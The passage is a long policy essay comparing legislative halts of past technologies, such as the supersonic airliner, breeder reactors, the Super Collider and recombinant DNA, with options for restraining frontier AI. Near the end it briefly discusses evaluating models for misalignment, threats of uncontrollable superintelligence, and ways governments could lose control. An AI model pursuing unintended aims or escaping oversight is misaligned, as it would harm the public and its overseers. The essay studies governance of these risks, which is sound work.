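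| Clinch River breeder, 1983 | Refused appropriation | Both parties, for and against nuclear power | Congress's auditors and budget office | Cheap uranium, rising cost | Stopped | Holds | None, foreign programs already existed |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Refused appropriation | Both parties, mostly to cut spending | Auditors, rival physicists | Deficit, rising cost | Stopped | Holds | To Europe |
| Austrian nuclear power, 1978 | Referendum, then ban | Half the voters, then every party | Public debates between experts | Plentiful hydropower | Stopped | Holds | None |
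| Danish nuclear power, 1985 | Resolution, later a ban | The left and a centrist party | Researchers' alternative plans | Coal and gas available | Stopped | Holds, under review | None |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Phase-out | Almost every party | Official commissions | Profitable plants, growing renewables | Stopped | Holds, though an earlier law did not | Some imported electricity |
| British embryo research, 1990 | Licensing | Free vote across parties | Official committee, scientists, patients | Work needed little money | Redirected | Holds | Little |
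| US embryo research, 1996 | Rider | Republicans, later both parties | Expert panel that Congress overruled | Private money available | Redirected | Renewed every year | To companies, charities and states |
| Anti-satellite tests, 1985 | Rider | Arms control supporters in both parties | Outside scientists, congressional staff | Rising cost | Stopped | About three years | Partly to missile defense |
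| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Rider | Both parties, over privacy | Press, a report Congress ordered | Few jobs at stake | Stopped in public | Holds on paper | To intelligence agencies |

### Majorities with different reasons

At least five of these majorities included people who wanted different things. Opponents of nuclear power voted against Clinch River alongside people who wanted more nuclear power. The airliner and the collider each lost the support of members who liked the technology but objected to its price. In Austria, some voters probably rejected Zwentendorf to embarrass the chancellor. Germany's Ethics Commission offered conservatives and Greens separate arguments for the same law.

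An unlikely alliance also attracts attention. Sokolski recalls journalists describing conservatives turning against Clinch River as "man bites dog," and he thinks the coverage made wavering members of Congress reconsider.

These majorities usually held while members only had to reject something, but split when they had to agree on a general rule. Congress banned anti-satellite tests for a year at a time but narrowly declined to make the ban permanent. The critics who ended Total Information Awareness never passed Feingold's wider moratorium on data mining. The human cloning bans also failed once members had to agree on what a ban should cover.

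A measure passed by one side of politics can last. The American embryo rider began as a Republican measure and has stayed in force for 30 years under both parties, whereas Germany's 2002 phase-out lasted only until its opponents won an election.

### Where legislators got their facts

An unfavorable official review had little effect by itself. The government's own doubts about the supersonic airliner hardly affected how legislators voted until witnesses repeated them in public hearings and voters began to care.

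Outside scientists could speak freely, but legislators got their help only if one of them took an interest. Suisman finds in *The Great Boomdoggle* that until 1966 opposition to the supersonic airliner revolved largely around the Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lundberg. Supporters could dismiss such critics as alarmists. One supporter, quoted at the start of *The Supersonic Transport*, was alarmed that prominent scientists would lend their names to "far-fetched and hypothetical possibilities".

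Insiders knew more but often had to help in secret. Sokolski says that staff at the White House budget office sent him information and guidance to use against Clinch River while the administration officially supported it.

Auditors had a different advantage, because they could make an agency answer questions. In 1983 Representative John Dingell asked GAO where the reactor's plutonium would come from. The Energy Department replied that the reactor needed 6.2 tons for its first five years, which would come mostly from the nuclear weapons stockpile and cost between $143 million and $1.2 billion. A volunteer could hardly have obtained that answer. But auditors are best at judging costs and management, and they couldn't tell Congress whether finding the Higgs boson was worth $11 billion.

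Official commissions were most useful where members disagreed about values. Warnock's committee and Germany's Ethics Commission both made proposals that people with different moral views could vote for. But governments choose a commission's members and deadline, so a commission is a poor check on a government that has already decided what to do.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own office for studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* describes the office's 12-member board, split evenly between the parties and between the chambers, and its more than 750 studies on subjects from Alzheimer's disease to automation. The reports set out risks and benefits without telling members what to do, so both sides in a debate could cite the same report. *The OTA Legacy*, by the office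 itself, distinguishes its work from that of GAO, which mainly evaluated existing programs, and the Congressional Research Service, which answered members' questions quickly but in less technical depth.

Conservatives came to distrust the office, though GAO had found in 1977 that it made significant contributions. In a 1980 book, the journalist Donald Lambro called its studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective" and said it favored the causes of Senator Edward Kennedy and other liberals. The office's critical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program later made it more enemies.

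The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, and it closed on September 29, 1995. *Choosing Our Technological Futures* (Anderson, 2025) attributes the decision partly to the office's reputation as a tool of liberal policy. Anderson also thinks that interest in technology assessment declined because Americans increasingly trusted markets to decide which technologies were worth having. Not every Republican wanted the office to close. The day before it did, its last chairman, New York Republican Amo Houghton, praised its work on the social and economic effects of rapid technological change (*In Memoriam*, Houghton, 1995).

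Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but attempts to revive it have failed. GAO has taken over part of the office's work. It began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a separate science and technology team in 2019.

Without the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress probably finds it harder to judge an unfamiliar technology, but it doesn't seem to need such an office to stop a program, since it ended the airliner before the office existed and Total Information Awareness after it had closed. The office could also be slow. In 1976, 30 representatives asked for a study of recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. The office's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a broader report that grew out of their request, appeared after Congress had stopped considering bills on the subject.

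### Budgets, costs, demand and substitutes

A tight budget makes big projects vulnerable, but it doesn't determine which ones Congress will cancel. According to *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll 1995), by the year of the collider vote Congress and President Clinton had agreed to hold discretionary spending, the part Congress sets annually, at roughly its 1993 level with no allowance for inflation. Research and development made up about an eighth of that spending, and its budget for fiscal 1994 fell by $1.9 billion, or more than 5% after inflation. Yet the space station survived, and the Advanced Technology Program, which subsidized companies' research, grew that year from $68 million to $200 million.

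Rising costs don't distinguish the stopped projects from the others either, since the station's estimate had risen by more than the collider's. Cohen and Noll explain that nobody can specify the results of research in advance, so the government usually agrees to cover a contractor's costs, and these contracts are notorious for going over budget.

Weak demand could explain why the airliner and the breeder were stopped. But Linda Cohen told Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that the assumptions behind the breeder had already failed by 1975, and the government kept trying to build the Clinch River breeder for another eight years. Weak demand does not explain why Germany closed nuclear plants that were making money.

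Of the features that the stopped technologies share, the availability of a usable substitute has the fewest exceptions. Airlines had ordinary jets, and utilities had ordinary reactors. Austria had hydropower, Denmark had coal and gas, and American physicists could join the European collider. Sweden, by contrast, depended on reactors for about half its electricity and gave up its phase-out. British MPs could find no other way to study early human development, so they chose to license embryo research rather than ban it.

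Almost any technology has some substitute that is easy to identify after the vote, but supporters of the supersonic airliner would have denied that a slower aircraft could replace it. The explanation depends on whether legislators believed at the time that they could do without the technology, which is clear from the records only in some cases, such as Denmark's.

### Why Congress keeps failing programs alive

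In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six federal programs meant to produce commercial technology: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. The title refers to spending that politicians steer to their own districts. Cohen judged only the satellites worth their cost, though she also considered solar cells a technical success.

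Their theory starts with a good reason for public funding. Other companies can copy a new idea, so the inventor captures only part of its value, and private firms do too little research. A government can correct this by paying for early work to find out whether an idea is promising. If the results are bad, it should scale the program back and return to cheaper research. Cohen said the government failed to do this in four of the six cases, and she called them failures for that reason, not because they failed to make money.

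Politicians find it hard to scale back a failing project because the wages a company would count as a loss are, to a member of Congress, jobs in the district. According to The American Prospect's summary of the book, this pressure is strongest once a project is running, because canceling it would then destroy existing jobs rather than possible ones. Questions about costs and benefits therefore have the most influence before the work begins. Researchers respond to the same incentives, and Cohen said they had learned to make a project so big that "it becomes a monster in its own right".

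The theory also predicts that medium-sized projects are the hardest to stop. Legislators have little to gain from protecting a very small project, and a very large one attracts so much attention that party and ideology matter more than local jobs.

Clinch River's long survival fits this account well. Its managers placed subcontracts across the country, and as costs rose they cut the breeder research that might have been useful later. The theory does less to explain why the reactor lost in 1983, when those jobs were still at stake. The airliner fits the prediction about visibility, because its sponsors' usual methods stopped working once the public heard of it. But party mattered less than the theory suggests, since both parties were split over the airliner, the reactor and the collider.

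The location of the jobs helps explain why Congress stopped the collider after construction had begun, which otherwise seems to contradict the theory. AIP's *The ’80s-era transition in US science project politics* (2025) reports that the competition for the site drew 43 proposals from around the country, many of which cost more than $1 million to prepare. Congressional interest faded quickly once only the Texas site remained.

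The cancellation of an earlier accelerator supports the theory more directly. In 1983 the Energy Department decided to cancel ISABELLE, a collider under development at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. According to Alvin Trivelpiece, the official responsible, the local congressman agreed not to fight the decision as long as the department protected jobs at the laboratory.

Total Information Awareness fits the theory because it was a small program with few local jobs. Austria abandoned a finished plant, which should be hardest to do, but voters decided this in a national referendum, and most of them had no job at the plant to protect. The theory explains little about embryo research, where legislators disagreed mainly about morality.

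### The problem of studying only successful votes

Comparing only cancelled technologies can't show why they were cancelled. Even if prominent scientists criticized every one of them, that criticism would explain the cancellations only if the technologies that survived had fewer such critics. Otherwise, big technologies may attract this criticism whether or not they are stopped.

The airliner and the breeder reactor both survived votes for years before they lost, so we can learn a little by asking what changed while the technology stayed much the same. But all these projects lost in the end, which makes them poor evidence about what protects a technology permanently. Recombinant DNA is better evidence, because scientists raised an alarm, voters took it seriously and legislators wrote bills, yet Congress never passed a law.

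### Recombinant DNA and the scientists' pause

By the early 1970s biologists could use enzymes to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different organisms. They could put the combined DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The technique raised the prospect of new medicines and a way to study individual genes.

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how Janet Mertz, a graduate student, described the plans at a workshop in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*, "a bug that grows in your gut". Biologists already had reason to worry about SV40 because it had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine.

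*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first, smaller safety conference in 1973 to Mertz's plan. In 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to pause two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first type as giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself.

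About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules and to keep putting off some experiments. Only two attendees, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, warned against regulating risks that nobody could measure, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, later wrote in his memoir that the rules restricted experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out how dangerous the work was.

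In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory safety, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms with airlocks. NIH could enforce them by withdrawing grants, which gave it little power over companies. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. But Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), a briefing for Congress written much closer to the events, says that most companies complied voluntarily.

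### Cambridge and Congress

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate on banning all of the research, including at Harvard and MIT. Mayor Alfred Vellucci feared that something "such as a Frankenstein" might escape from a laboratory, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The council persuaded the universities to accept a moratorium on experiments at the second-highest safety level while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council overruled Vellucci and let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's.

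The moratorium lasted about half a year and ended with a decision that both the city and the universities could accept. It was easier to end than many pauses because the council had given the board a specific question and a set of national rules to start from.

*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists five more towns that regulated the research after Cambridge did, along with the states of Maryland and New York. Biologists lobbied hard against one New York bill, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 as a restriction on academic freedom.

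In Congress, Senator Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy and "making it in private". His bill for a commission to study such advances had two Republican cosponsors and passed the Senate in May 1976, but it died in the House. After the guidelines came out, members introduced many more bills. Spivak and colleagues count 14 by the end of 1978, and the National Library of Medicine counts at least 12 by 1979. Some would have set up study commissions, while others would have required licenses and punished violations with fines or prison.

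Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that Kennedy's 1977 bill would have given control of DNA research to an 11-member national commission, with six members from outside biology. *Time* called federal legislation "impending". People thus thought the law was inevitable, much as others have thought technologies were, but Congress passed none of the bills.

### Why no bill passed

One explanation is that the experts changed their minds. In 1977, Sullivan observed in *Legislative the Laboratories* that the legislation was advancing just as several people who had raised the alarm became convinced that the work could be done safely. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that 137 participants at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill that June. Scientists also feared that the bill would give too much authority to laypeople and let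 states and cities impose stricter rules.

Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House health subcommittee, gave a more bureaucratic explanation in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo written around the start of 1978. He said that nearly everyone, including the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists, wanted the NIH guidelines to apply to private work too. But members proposed so many amendments about procedure that the bills lost momentum in committee. Universities wanted federal law to override local rules, which environmental groups opposed. Xconomy adds that the chairs of the House committee and its subcommittee disliked each other.

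Zimmerman was promoting a new bill, so he had a reason to make the disagreement look superficial. The bill would have extended the guidelines to everyone for only two years, with a civil penalty of $5,000 for violations. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed", but it also failed, which suggests that the disagreement went deeper. The National Library of Medicine describes a Congress divided among members who wanted strong penalties, those who trusted scientists to regulate themselves and those who preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

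Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technology's promise may have outweighed the concerns, and point to the production of human insulin in bacteria. Genentech announced that result in September 1978, a year after Kennedy had put off his bill, so it can't explain the first failure, but it may have made later attempts at legislation less attractive. Politicians also came to see biotechnology as an industry that Japan might take over if the United States held back.

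The guidelines probably mattered most, because members of Congress who did nothing could still say that somebody was supervising the work. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how researchers in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene in early 1977 with material that NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with certified material. Senators questioned them sharply that November, but Congress still didn't pass a law.

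Like the American biologists, British embryo researchers restrained themselves before Parliament acted. But the British researchers had seen MPs vote for a ban in 1985, and a licensing law would protect them from another attempt. The American biologists already had rules they could accept, so a law was mostly a threat to them. The British government also drafted the 1990 bill itself and gave it enough parliamentary time, which Kennedy could not do.

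Some work moved even without a federal law. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis left for a more secure laboratory in New York, and the new company Biogen put its first major laboratory in Geneva.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in January 1979, and no epidemic followed. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by at most two or three years. He still defends the caution, because in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger.

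### What still separates stopped from spared

Prominent scientific critics, public fear and bipartisan sponsorship of a bill all look weaker as causes once recombinant DNA is included in the comparison, because it had all three and no federal law followed. The contrast with the canceled projects is imperfect, though, because most of the bills would have regulated the research rather than stopped it. Congress left it to NIH to redirect the research.

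The form of the decision seems to matter more. Congress could end the airliner, the reactor and the collider just by refusing to fund them. The recombinant DNA and cloning bills needed definitions, penalties and, in some cases, a new agency, and each detail gave somebody a reason to object. Britain and Germany passed complicated laws, but in both countries the government wanted one and could organize a majority.

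Whether the people who wanted a technology had an alternative also seems to matter. Most users of the stopped technologies had one, while biologists had no other way to do what recombinant DNA allowed. Concentrated benefits also appear to help opponents, as the collider suggests, but Congress stopped the airliner even though Boeing had subcontractors across the country.

Ten decisions are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. At least seven may have influenced the outcomes: a mixed coalition, independent information, a simple way to refuse, a tight budget, rising costs, weak demand and a good substitute. Even if each were either present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them.

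The cases aren't independent. Six come from the US Congress, and some of the same people, including Garwin and Bumpers, took part in more than one. Several results were so close that a small accident could have reversed them. If one more representative had voted against the space station in June 1993, it would probably appear in the table as another cancellation, and the argument that spreading contracts protects a program would look much weaker.

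## How far the cases apply to frontier AI

Congress ended the airliner, the reactor and the collider by refusing to fund them. It funds so little of frontier AI that withdrawing its money would hardly slow the work. This is the largest difference between AI and the earlier technologies, though a few other differences make AI easier to restrain.

### Who pays

By the end of 1966 the federal government had agreed to pay 90% of the cost of developing the supersonic airliner, whereas private companies pay for most of the AI build-out. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the latest estimates that four of the largest have given investors for their 2026 spending on buildings and equipment.

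| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion, including up to $88 billion from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some of this money has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

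Federal agencies requested $3.1 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2024 (Petersen 2026), less than 0.5% of the four companies' total. The federal figure is two years old and covers research rather than construction, but no plausible correction would close the gap. President Trump's request for all federal research and development in fiscal 2026 was $181.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Even if Congress refused the whole request, it would remove only about a quarter as much money as these companies plan to spend.

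Congress has more influence over AI companies through government purchases. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, up from $4.3 billion in 2024. That is what the contracts could be worth in full, so a single year's payments are probably much smaller. A rider could still forbid the Pentagon to buy from any company that refuses outside inspection, though like the rider on embryo research, it would bind only those who want government money.

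AI once depended much more on public funding. One of the cases in Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year program to develop "machines that think". The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

Investors could now restrain frontier AI in a way that Congress can't. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about this spending. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. If lenders stay nervous, restrictions might become easier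 to pass, since Congress turned against the supersonic airliner and the breeder reactor when costs were rising and private backers were reluctant. But the companies have also made commitments that are hard to escape, including $924 billion of future purchases by Alphabet alone.

### Tools that bind private companies

| Tool | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Stop a company from training or releasing a model without approval | The regulator must judge dangers that are hard to measure |
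| Construction permits and grid connections | Delay new data centers | Existing computers keep running, and builders can go elsewhere |
| Chip controls | Limit who can buy or rent the hardware | Smuggling |
| Liability | Make companies pay for harm | A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns |
| Training-compute threshold | Forbid or license the largest training runs | Better methods make any fixed number obsolete |

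Permits and grid connections already slow the AI industry. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026) lists them, along with late gas turbines and environmental clearance, among the delays that hold back AI and raise its costs. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from California, has a reason to stress these delays, because he wants Congress to create a single, faster permitting process. But physical bottlenecks do matter. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending estimate by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

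A liability law would let legislators avoid defining a dangerous model, because a court would decide after an accident who had caused it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes how nuclear law often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents, limits the total damages, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Such a law might make AI companies more careful, especially if insurers demanded safety measures, but it would be unlikely to stop their work. A limit on damages would also subsidize the companies, because the public would bear any loss above it.

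Licensing and compute thresholds are closer to the British law on embryos. That law has been easy to enforce partly because an inspector can check one number, the embryo's age. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the number of calculations a company uses to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and to supervise those above 10^22. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the higher limit. It sets the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

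Enforcing the limit would mean monitoring the chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why this might work. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, a few factories make nearly all of them, and most are in large data centers. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, so preventing the training is much easier than controlling a model afterward. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility.

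A limit on the computation used to train AI would become outdated in a way that the 14-day limit on embryo research does not, because AI researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. Barnett cites estimates that the number of calculations needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slowest of these rates, 16 chips of the same kind could train an equally capable model in the same time about eight years from now. At the fastest rate, they could do so about two years from now. A legislature would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually be regulating machines that many small businesses own.

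Barnett proposes restricting some AI research as well, possibly by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. This would go further than the embryo law, which controls laboratory work but lets scientists think and publish freely. In the United States, opponents would probably challenge such restrictions as a violation of free speech.

### Demand for AI

Most of the stopped programs had few willing customers, whereas more than a billion people use AI. Businesses want it too. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

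Maas, who thinks people underestimate how often societies have held technologies back, concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Many abandoned technologies would have taken a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell in the meantime. A single institution often controlled the work, and the public sometimes disliked the technology. Since Maas wrote this in 2022, before ChatGPT, AI companies have found many products to sell while they continue development, which strengthens his point. But public dislike of AI has also grown, as the votes on data centers show.

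In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a broader argument based on AI's economic value. They consider AI that could replace most human labor and might raise economic output tenfold or more. They find few if any comparable technologies in history, and no convincing evidence that regulation could have held one back for long. Their nearest example is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of important machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the bans looked futile, and Parliament repealed them.

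That example is weaker than it looks, because England was using the machines at home and only wanted to keep foreigners from copying them. It shows how hard it is to contain a technology already in use, but it is little evidence of whether a country can decline to develop one. Maas gives an English example that suggests the opposite. For centuries nobody built mechanized sawmills there, because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Sawmills were worth far less than AI might be, but the case suggests that doubt about the law can keep private investors away.

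Erdil and Besiroglu also make a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to them. They think regulation is unlikely to hold growth to its historical rate for several decades, but accept that it may delay AI's effects. They also think AI's need for large amounts of hardware has made regulation more plausible than it seemed a decade earlier, especially if visible failures frighten people into acting. So a legislature could accept their whole argument and still seek five more years for safety research.

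Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, think demand for AI is less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars under a ban, though ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". They would also exempt medical AI if it were supervised and stayed narrow. If they are right, the AI people already use is a usable substitute for frontier AI, as most of the stopped technologies had.

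Many users might accept this, but investors would find it much harder to accept. The companies are building data centers for models better than today's, and some of today's products aren't yet profitable. Meta has told investors that its Muse AI needs to become more than ten times as efficient before it can make money. The research that would make it cheaper to run overlaps with the research Barnett wants to restrict. A ban that left chatbots untouched could still cause large losses, and shareholders and pension funds would complain to their representatives.

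Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that restricting technology is routine. The United States regulates drugs, housing, nuclear power and childcare, and every state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. They think much of this regulation is excessive, but take it as proof that governments can slow a technology when they want to. These rules are good evidence against the claim that nothing can be slowed. But a ban on superintelligence would have to stop its development in every country, whereas most of these rules only make an activity slower or more expensive, and they work even if other countries don't have them.

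### China and the published models

Liccardo believes that no amount of regulation will stop AI, and that slowing down "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century." Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, accept part of this. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

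The gap may now be smaller. Open-weight models are trained models that their developers publish for anyone to download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. No legislature can recall a published model, and Barnett notes that the largest take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

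Displacement is also more worrying for AI than it was for the supersonic airliner or the breeder reactor. Other countries kept developing both after Congress stopped, but gained little because few customers wanted the results. A country that kept developing AI while the United States paused would already have customers for it.

Chinese companies are three months behind while American companies are still showing them what works, so the gap doesn't show how quickly they would advance alone. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because most new work in an industry comes from a few places that are hard to build or move. Once an invention exists, others know it is possible and can copy the design. On this view, an American pause would slow Chinese companies too, though nobody can say by how much. Chinese companies also depend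 on advanced chips. Since November 2026, the United States has required licenses for such chips in foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can win the race, because a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill its makers along with everyone else. If leaders in both countries believed this, neither would have a reason to race. A race could still happen if only one side believed it, or if each doubted the other's sincerity.

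Legislators could copy the condition in the 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests, so that American limits on AI would lapse if China exceeded them. But a training run inside a military data center is much easier to hide than a Soviet anti-satellite test, which the United States could see from the ground. Barnett suggests monitoring power supplies, satellite images and chip purchases, with inspections where countries allow them. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust.

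Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of this kind, led by the United States and China. They admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### What nuclear history can tell us

Supporters and opponents of restricting AI both cite nuclear technology. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames regulation for ending American reactor construction and leaving China to dominate the industry. It argues that a pause on data centers would do the same for AI because the country "cannot declare a global timeout."

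Hatz collects the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, but software leaves no such trace. Governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI, and AI is changing faster. Countries also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas many agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies won't work.

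In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would make the American lead permanent. China might see a freeze on AI the same way if it came while American companies were ahead.

The answer also depends on whether AI is compared to nuclear power or nuclear weapons. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will more closely resemble the weapons, because it could bring both great wealth and a military advantage. Arms control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without preventing it. The parliaments of Austria, Denmark and Germany gave up nuclear power, which other fuels could replace. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, those votes are poor guides to AI, and treaties would matter more than domestic laws. Legislators would still have a say, since US treaties need a two-thirds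 vote in the Senate.

### What outsiders can learn about the models

Critics of the supersonic airliner could estimate its boom and running costs from public information before anyone had built the aircraft. Nobody can do the same for a frontier model. Barnett writes that developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and that even good test results are hard to convert into a level of risk. To judge the risk, an outsider therefore needs access to the model itself, and often to the company's records.

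A few outsiders now have inside access to AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

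These evaluators are better placed than Richard Garwin, whose report on the airliner stayed secret until after the votes. METR has published a critical review while the decisions are still open. It agreed that the risk from misaligned Anthropic models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was probably low. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

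But METR can't compel a company to answer questions, as Congress's auditors could compel an agency. It sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and a company with more to hide can decline to invite anyone. Barnett recommends that governments protect employees who reveal problems and require developers to report accidents, their models' capabilities and their stocks of chips. He also suggests resident inspectors like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Legislators could support these measures without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

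### Years against months

Most of the earlier decisions took longer than the whole period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

| Technology | Starting point | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Kennedy's announcement, 1963 | 1971 | 8 years |
| Clinch River breeder | Law authorizing the plant, 1970 | 1983 | 13 years |
| Super Collider | First cost estimate for Congress, 1987 | 1993 | 6 years |
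| Danish nuclear power | Petition and alternative plan, 1976 | 1985 | 9 years |
| British embryo research | Warnock committee, 1982 | 1990 | 8 years |
| Anti-satellite weapon | Order to develop it, January 1977 | December 1985 | Almost 9 years |
| Total Information Awareness | Pentagon office, January 2002 | September 2003 | Under 2 years |
| German phase-out | Fukushima, March 2011 | June 2011 | Under 4 months |

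If Congress took as long to decide on the Sanders–Casar bill as it did on the airliner, it would decide in 2034. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research are earlier, ranging from 2028 to 2033. Spending is also accelerating, and in the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent 84% as much as in all of 2024.

Legislators could partly recreate the conditions behind the two fast decisions. Congress needed only a few sentences in a spending bill to end Total Information Awareness. Germany had passed a nuclear phase-out law nine years before Fukushima, so Merkel's government could build on it. A legislature could prepare for AI in the same way by creating a regulator, a register of chips and a way to verify how companies use them, even if it did not yet plan to halt anything.

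This is close to what Barnett advises. He describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Opponents of the airliner and the breeder lost votes for years, but they got another chance with each new budget and eventually won. Opponents of frontier AI might not get those extra chances, and Barnett adds that the last one could pass without anyone noticing.

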